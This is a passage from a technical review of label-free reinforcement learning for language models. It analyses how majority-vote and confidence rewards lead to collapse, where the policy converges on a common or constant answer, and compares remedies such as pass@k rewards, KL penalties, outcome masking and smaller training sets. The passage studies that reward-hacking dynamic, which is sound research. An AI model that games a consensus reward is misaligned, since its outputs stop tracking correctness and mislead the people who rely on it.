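The policy changes about twice as fast under the pass@4 reward as under the single-answer reward early on, and far more slowly later. In this model, it passes through the same distributions under both rewards, so a wrong majority still takes over, but much later. If the right answer starts at 20% against a wrong majority of 40%, it has a third of the probability outside the majority answer, which is 1.7% of the total at $t=10{,}000$.

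This simplified calculation leaves out sampling noise and the effect of other prompts, which could easily dominate once pass@k's own push becomes weak. With 16 rollouts and a minority share of 5%, MaxPO with $k=4$ produces no update in 99% of groups, because an update requires at least four rollouts to disagree. Updates from other prompts would then determine what happens.

### Combining pass@k with a KL penalty

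Pass@k might do more in combination with a KL penalty to a fixed reference model. Under pass@k the reward's push fades as agreement grows, so even a small penalty can balance it. If the majority answer starts at $q_0$, the balance point is where

$$k(1-q)^{k-1} = \beta\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)$$

For $k=4$ and a starting share of 40%, the majority settles at about 91% with $\beta=0.001$, 86% with $\beta=0.005$ and 83% with $\beta=0.01$. The ordinary reward would take it to almost 100% in all three cases. This would change the final share as well as the speed, but it too is a single-prompt result that needs testing.

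Rewarding pass@k also offers little extra protection against a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose the starting model gives that answer one time in 10,000. At $\beta=0.005$, a policy that always gives it scores 0.044 below the best policy under pass@4, compared with 0.042 under the ordinary reward.

### Normalisation can cancel the effect

GRPO's division by the standard deviation (z-scoring) can cancel MaxPO's effect. Within a group, MaxPO's advantages are the ordinary ones multiplied by a common factor, so dividing them by their standard deviation removes that factor and leaves exactly the GRPO advantages. To keep that effect, a label-free run would have to use the unnormalised values, as RLOO does.

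One published variant, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse, divides by the standard deviation of the pass@k outcome instead. With large groups, the same calculation gives a minority share of $(kt/2)^{-2/k}$, which is 0.007 at $t=10{,}000$ and $k=4$. This keeps part of the effect, since the share is lower than the 0.05 without normalisation but far above the $4/t^2$ that ordinary GRPO would give.

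### A reward for sets of answers

A reward can keep minority answers without a penalty only if it allows for doubt about which answer is right. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) defines set reinforcement learning as training on a joint score for several responses that no reward for single responses could reproduce. Its example multiplies the responses' average reward by a measure of their diversity and gives each response the same credit.

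Under voting, much would depend on how diversity is measured. A measure based on the text would reward random tokens placed before the same answer. A measure based on the number of distinct answers would reward disagreement for its own sake. If diversity runs from 0 for four matching answers to 1 for four different ones, four rollouts that agree would score zero and a split of two, one and one would score highest, even when the most common answer is right.

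Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid using a separate diversity measure. Their policy writes several answers in one response, and each answer gets several scores, such as one for each test a program passes. The trainer draws random weightings of those scores, finds the best answer under each, and averages the results. They prove that the best sets contain distinct answers when enough different answers are best under some weighting. With only one score per answer, which is all a majority vote supplies, the method reduces to best-of-$m$ training. They also describe two related methods, ROSA and ReMax, which maximise the expected best reward when the reward function is uncertain.

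That last idea could be adapted to voting. Let the starting model vote once, and treat the share $b(a)$ of each answer as the probability that it is right. The trainer would then maximise

$$\sum_a b(a)\left[1-(1-q(a))^k\right]$$

where $q(a)$ is the current policy's share of answer $a$. Take a prompt where a wrong answer starts with 40%, the right one with 20%, and the rest are scattered. With $k=4$, the optimum gives the wrong answer 56% and the right one 44%, so pass@4 rises from 59% to 90%. Ordinary voting would eventually reduce it to zero. The cost appears on prompts where the 40% answer is right, since pass@1 there stops at 56% instead of approaching 100%. A constant answer would earn little, because the stored shares for it are low on most prompts.

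Using the current votes for $b(a)$ would be riskier, because each rollout would earn $k\,v(1-v)^{k-1}$, where $v$ is its answer's share of the vote. If 28 of 32 rollouts agree and the other four share a different answer, each of the 28 earns 0.007 and each of the other four earns 0.33. Training would push the two answers toward a tie even if the majority were right. Even with stored votes, the objective can't recover a rare right answer. In the example above, any answer that started below about 3% would lose its share entirely.

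## Whether diversity measures prevent, delay or only slow collapse

A reward based on stored votes changes the policy that training moves toward. Clipping, pass@k under ordinary voting and a KL penalty with a moving reference mostly change how quickly training reaches the policy it would have reached without them. Both kinds of run can look stable over a few hundred steps, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't distinguish them.

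### Three claims and a test

A claim that a measure helps against collapse can mean any of these:

- **It prevents collapse.** Training ends at a different policy, whose accuracy holds up however long the run continues.
- **It delays collapse.** The run ends as badly as before, but the decline starts later, after the policy has made gains that it would otherwise have missed.
- **It slows collapse.** The policy passes through the same states in the same order and takes more steps to do so.

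A run that is only slowed also starts to decline at a later step, so counting steps can't distinguish delay from slowing. Plotting accuracy against how far the policy has sharpened separates the two, because runs that differ only in speed fall on the same curve.

Take again the 100 questions where the most probable answer starts with a 60% share and is right on 60 of them. On the other 40, the right answer holds half of the remaining probability. Suppose run B sharpens four times as slowly as run A:

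| Majority share | pass@8 | Step at which A gets there | Step at which B gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 83% | 50 | 200 |
| 90% | 73% | 100 | 400 |
| 99% | 62% | 200 | 800 |

At step 200, B's pass@8 is 21 points higher than A's, but B will lose those points by step 800. A measure that delayed the decline would lift B's curve above A's for a while, but both would end at the same point. A measure can also prevent collapse by stopping the run partway along the same curve. A KL penalty to a fixed reference with β = 0.5 should stop this example at a share of about 92%.

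The choice of horizontal axis matters because some measures can miss collapse. The majority share on each prompt can't show whether a policy gives the same answer to every prompt, so detecting that failure requires counting distinct answers across a batch. Divergence from the starting model is not always a reliable sign of collapse either. It jumped when SRT collapsed, but *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting collapsed to near-zero accuracy while divergence stayed low. Averaging over tokens could explain this. If five answer tokens in a 400-token response each diverge by 7.5 nats and the rest don't change, the average is only 0.09 nats per token.

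Slowing collapse can also be good enough. In the earlier decay-rate calculation, the last stage of sharpening under pass@4 would come only after any real run had ended.

### Settings that mostly change the timing

The most thorough study of timing comes from He and colleagues. They started from their default run on the DAPO problems, which has 64 prompts per step and takes about 270 steps for one pass through the data. They changed one setting at a time and got these results with voting:

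| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer rollouts per prompt | Stable for the whole pass |
| Mini-batch of 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable pseudo-labels from early on |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, with lower peak accuracy |
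| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

He and colleagues explain the effect of group size by arguing that a larger sample makes the majority more confident and so amplifies it. But their formula for one update doesn't include the number of rollouts, and GRPO's normalisation gives a more specific reason. When 98% of responses have the majority answer, 85% of groups of eight are unanimous and contribute nothing to the update, compared with 52% of groups of 32. Calculated as in the KL section, the average push toward the majority is 0.050 with eight rollouts and 0.093 with 32. Small groups therefore sharpen more slowly in the late stages, but still toward the majority answer.

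A mini-batch is the part of a batch that the trainer uses for one parameter update. With a mini-batch of 64 prompts, the trainer makes one update before sampling new rollouts, but with a mini-batch of one it makes 64, so most updates rely on votes from an earlier version of the policy. According to He and colleagues, these stale rewards cause the early collapse.

The difference seems to be mostly in speed if we count updates instead of steps. Twenty steps of 64 updates make 1,280 updates, and their longest run lasted about 1,000 steps, presumably with one update each. The comparison is rough because updates from a single prompt are noisy.

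Sampling temperature $T$ raises every next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22 at a temperature of 1.2, and 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13 at 0.6. A temperature above 1 adds less variety as the policy sharpens. If the policy gives one token 99% and another 1%, sampling at 1.2 draws the rarer token about 2% of the time. When the reward is agreement with the majority vote, GRPO then penalises the additional dissenting rollouts, which trains the policy to produce fewer of them.

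Confidence rewards responded better to temperature. At a temperature of 1.2, collapse came much later with token entropy, trajectory-level and raw-probability rewards, and the model's confidence was more closely related to correctness. This suggests that the higher temperature delayed collapse rather than only slowing it, because the reward became more informative. The exception was self-certainty, where token entropy stayed high at 1.2, the policy never settled, and accuracy was lower than at 1.0.

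He and colleagues then combined every setting that had helped and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation of these rewards and not an engineering problem.

The study's experiments show only that temperature, mini-batch size, group size and a weak KL penalty did not prevent collapse, alone or together. The study did not test entropy bonuses, wider clipping limits, KL-Cov, pass@k rewards or a strong KL penalty.

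The comparison across models is stronger evidence that these settings affect the speed of collapse. With mini-batches of one, seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families trained for between 14 and 195 steps before nearly all their voting rewards were wrong. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts shifted these times but left the models in roughly the same order, as one would expect if each model followed its own path to collapse and the settings changed only its speed.

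The smaller model lasted longer in both comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for considerably longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that more capacity makes a model more sensitive to noisy pseudo-labels. Larger models may also learn more per step, which plotting the results against majority share would reveal.

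### Stability without diversity

Reducing the training set to 128 problems or fewer did more than any of those settings, keeping accuracy stable in He and colleagues' 600-step runs. With 32 prompts per step, the model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem set and about 37 times in the 512-problem set. Across three random seeds, training never collapsed on the smaller set and always collapsed on the larger one, so repetition alone can't be the cause. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

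By the definitions above, this counts as prevention, at least over 600 steps. But if Shafayat and colleagues are right about the vanishing gradient, the small set is stable because the policy loses its answer diversity.

Restoring diversity would restart the updates. Suppose each step uses 32 prompts with eight rollouts each. If 0.1% of rollouts dissent from the majority answer, 23% of steps contain at least one dissenting rollout. If a diversity measure held that share at 1%, 92% of steps would contain at least one, and GRPO would penalise each one heavily. This would be harmless where the majority is right, but it would keep changing parameters that could otherwise have stayed the same.

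The same result weakens some of the evidence for methods tested with TTRL, including CoRE, Hi-TTRL and TTRL-Guard. Many of their test sets contain between 30 and 500 problems, and plain voting can be stable on sets of that size without any extra measure, although SPINE's experiments recorded a collapse on contest problems. A higher final score on 30 problems is therefore little evidence of whether a method would avoid collapse on 17,000.

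Training on easier problems also helped SRT. Shafayat and colleagues describe the result both as preventing reward hacking and as delaying it, but delay is the safer description. At 16 prompts per step, their three passes through the easiest third of the DAPO problems come to about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as accuracy took to peak on the full set. On the MATH problems, which are also easier than DAPO, training still collapsed, but only after more than 1,500 steps.

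### Blocking the gradient on the answer

The strongest claim of prevention so far comes from Ye and colleagues, whose method is called outcome-masked GRPO. They argue that voting uses the final answer twice, once to calculate the reward and once as text whose probability the update can raise. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to make common answer tokens more likely, whatever the question. Their method works as follows:

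1. Reward each rollout by the share of answers in its group that match its own, plus 1 for a readable boxed answer.
2. Estimate those shares from a larger pool. For every pair of rollouts, show the model both lines of reasoning and have it write only a short final answer, then add that answer to the pool.
3. Calculate GRPO advantages as usual.
4. Update the policy on the reasoning and formatting tokens only, leaving the tokens inside the answer box out of the reward term.

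They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 MATH problems. The average scores over nine benchmarks, which also cover code, instruction following and general knowledge, were:

| Model | Start | Voting | Masked | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

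For baselines that collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint, so the table understates the difference at the end of training.

Their stress test, which made ten passes through the data, is more informative about collapse. Voting ended in near-zero accuracy, self-certainty ended in confident repetition, and CoReward, which takes its pseudo-labels from reworded versions of the question, ended in high-entropy text. The masked run stayed close to the run with true answers. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back.

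Ten passes over the 7,500 problems take about 590 steps if each batch had 128 problems, as it did when Chen and colleagues trained JURY-RL on the same problems. The longest voting run by He and colleagues had more steps, so the collapse of plain voting within the same experiment is the better comparison.

Results with larger groups of rollouts give further support. With the mask but without the pairwise comparisons, the smallest model scored 34.4% on average after 300 steps of training with 64 rollouts per prompt, the same as with eight. Under ordinary voting, He and colleagues' run with 32 rollouts had collapsed by step 180.

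It isn't obvious why the mask should work, because it doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. A model whose reasoning always led to "1" would still have perfect agreement. Most solutions also state their result just before they box it, and the mask doesn't cover those tokens. The mask blocks the most direct way to learn a constant answer, but the policy could in principle still learn one indirectly.

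The KL penalty may explain this more fully. The mask removes the reward from the answer tokens, but the penalty still applies to every token. As earlier sections showed, small penalties are too weak to counteract a consensus reward. The answer tokens have no reward to counteract, so even a tiny coefficient pulls them toward the probabilities that the starting model would give after the same reasoning. This is an inference from the published objective. The main ablations don't test it, because they remove the mask, the soft reward and the pairwise comparisons but not the penalty.

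Ye and colleagues found that divergence on answer tokens rose sharply under voting but stayed low with the mask, while divergence on reasoning tokens also remained under control. A low, flat divergence would be expected if the mask prevents collapse, since divergence would rise gradually if the mask only slowed it.

A test of partial masks is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues let the answer tokens receive a fraction of the usual gradient:

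| Share of the reward gradient on answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stable |
| 0.25 | Almost the same as full masking |
| 0.50 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |

These results fit a threshold between 0.25 and 0.50, below which the penalty prevents collapse. The value may instead affect only how fast collapse happens, in which case a run at 0.25 would eventually decline. A longer run at 0.25 could show which explanation is right.

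The test-time results show what the mask preserves. Ye and colleagues report accuracy for one response and pass@k for 4 to 16 responses on five mathematics sets. Averaging each separately gives:

| Model | One response: start / voting / masked | Several responses: start / voting / masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3% / 38.0% / 41.5% | 49.6% / 47.3% / 52.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% / 33.2% / 34.2% | 46.3% / 37.0% / 44.0% |
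| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 46.9% / 46.8% | 56.8% / 52.2% / 55.2% |

Ye and colleagues note that voting lowered the Llama model's combined score, and they attribute the drop to convergence on wrong answers. However, the model's average single-response accuracy rose by almost six points while its average coverage fell by nine, which is ordinary sharpening rather than collapse.

Masking kept much more of the coverage, but on the two larger models pass@k ended a little below where it started, so the policy still narrowed. The mask seems to prevent a constant answer from spreading and to reduce, but not stop, the loss of minority answers.

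Masking requires a short answer in a known place, so it doesn't suit confidence rewards, which have no answer span to mask, or programming, where the whole program is the answer. Ye and colleagues tested the mask on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with plain voting avoided the immediate collapse but still declined late in training, so a stronger starting model doesn't seem to remove the need for a measure like masking.

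### Changing the reward when the majority may be wrong

JURY-RL avoids collapse by bringing in outside information from Lean. Chen and colleagues also tested what should happen when Lean can't confirm the majority answer. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average scores were:

| Reward when Lean can't confirm the majority | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward the majority anyway | 28.3% |
| Reward one candidate at random | 30.1% |
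| Reward nothing | 33.5% |
| ResZero, which favours the more popular minority answers | 35.4% |

In the variant that rewarded majority answers whether or not Lean confirmed them, accuracy on both AIME sets fell to zero. The verifier could not correct a wrong majority there. This variant also scored below plain voting at 32.6%, but Ye and colleagues report identical voting scores and take them from the best checkpoint, so the comparison may not be fair.

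The random reward doesn't favour the majority, so it shouldn't lock in a consensus the way voting does. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 37.0%, against 43.2% with no reward at all. Besides avoiding consensus, the policy needed updates that carried some information about which answers were better.

### Collapse with correct rewards

A run can fail even without wrong pseudo-labels. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that GRPO builds on, to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve programming problems. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the grader and 0 otherwise. In one run of the larger model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward stayed the same.

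The reward here was accuracy rather than consensus, so training destroyed the accuracy it was optimising. Changing the objective's optimum would not help, because a policy that writes failing programs already gets the lowest possible reward, so the failure must come from the path that training takes. Once almost every attempt fails, the policy gets no signal that would lead it back, as in the long Clip-Cov run.

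Lin suggests that early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, and that later training narrows the policy around brittle patterns and overwrites its general programming ability. This explanation hasn't been tested directly, but constraints on the parameters, including a KL-style one, did not prevent the decline.

Most of the experiments chained ten short training campaigns of 20 steps, each starting where the last one ended. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at the end of the chain was:

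| Method | Final pass@1 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 or fewer |
| REINFORCE, returning to the best checkpoint after each campaign | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, returning to the best checkpoint | 17.0% | 3 |

Within each campaign, accuracy fell by about 17 points from its peak. GRPO did not reduce that drop, but it helped the model carry more of its gains into the next campaign. Combining GRPO with returning to the best checkpoint improved results for two of three seeds, but one sudden failure in the last campaign pulled the average down. The drop typically began around step 17 of 20, so a check at the end of the campaign came too late.

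The collapse in the run that reached 81% may be unusually large. That run is a single seed, and a final accuracy of about 20% after a 17-point drop implies that the chained GRPO runs typically peaked under 40%. The pattern of collapse appeared across seeds at both model sizes, and a single run of Gemma-3-4B fell from a peak of 32.8% to zero.

Part of the instability of label-free methods may have nothing to do with votes. A measure that limits the damage from each update could prevent that part without changing the feedback between policy and reward. Training could then continue for much longer but still settle on the same answer.

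### Token entropy can recover without settling the question

Studies that train models with true answers often track token entropy instead of collapse. Hao and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping limit could slow or reverse the loss of token entropy. When models are trained by voting, however, rising token entropy wouldn't show that minority answers survive.

Two other methods in their comparison gave larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions to encourage exploration, but once entropy began to decline, it fell faster than under plain GRPO. Hao and colleagues show that uncertain positions change most in each update, whichever way the update points, so extra weight there speeds up whatever trend is under way. With a label-free reward, that trend is usually toward less variety.

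They also found that the covariance formula KL-Cov uses to choose its tokens had a correlation of 0.05 or less with the actual changes in entropy on the three models they tested. If KL-Cov is what delayed collapse in the label-free runs in *Two is better than one*, it may not have done so by controlling entropy as its designers intended. Those runs were too short to show whether collapse was prevented altogether.

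The table covers the measures with an available run length. When a result fits more than one claim, the last column gives the weakest one that explains it.

| Measure | Reward | Run length | Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 (He and colleagues) | Label-free | About 270 steps | Collapse about 40 steps later | Slows |
| Fewer rollouts, larger mini-batches and other stable settings combined (He and colleagues) | Label-free | About 1,000 steps | Collapse | Slows |
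| Sampling temperature of 1.2 with three confidence rewards (He and colleagues) | Label-free | About 270 steps | Later collapse, more informative confidence | Delays |
| At most 128 training problems (He and colleagues) | Label-free | 600 steps | Stable accuracy, unanimous answers | Prevents, by removing diversity |
| Easiest third of the problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | Label-free | About 1,090 steps | Accuracy held up | Delays |
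| KL-Cov with voting and self-certainty | Label-free | 340 steps | Smallest model lost 11% of its peak on GSM8K | Delays |
| Masked answer tokens (Ye and colleagues) | Label-free | Ten passes, probably about 590 steps | Close to training with true answers | Prevents, over this length |
| GRPO in place of REINFORCE (Lin) | True rewards | Ten campaigns of 20 steps | Higher final accuracy, same 17-point drop in each campaign | None within a campaign |
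| Clip-Cov | True rewards | About 4,000 steps | Sudden failure after step 3,600 | Delays at most |
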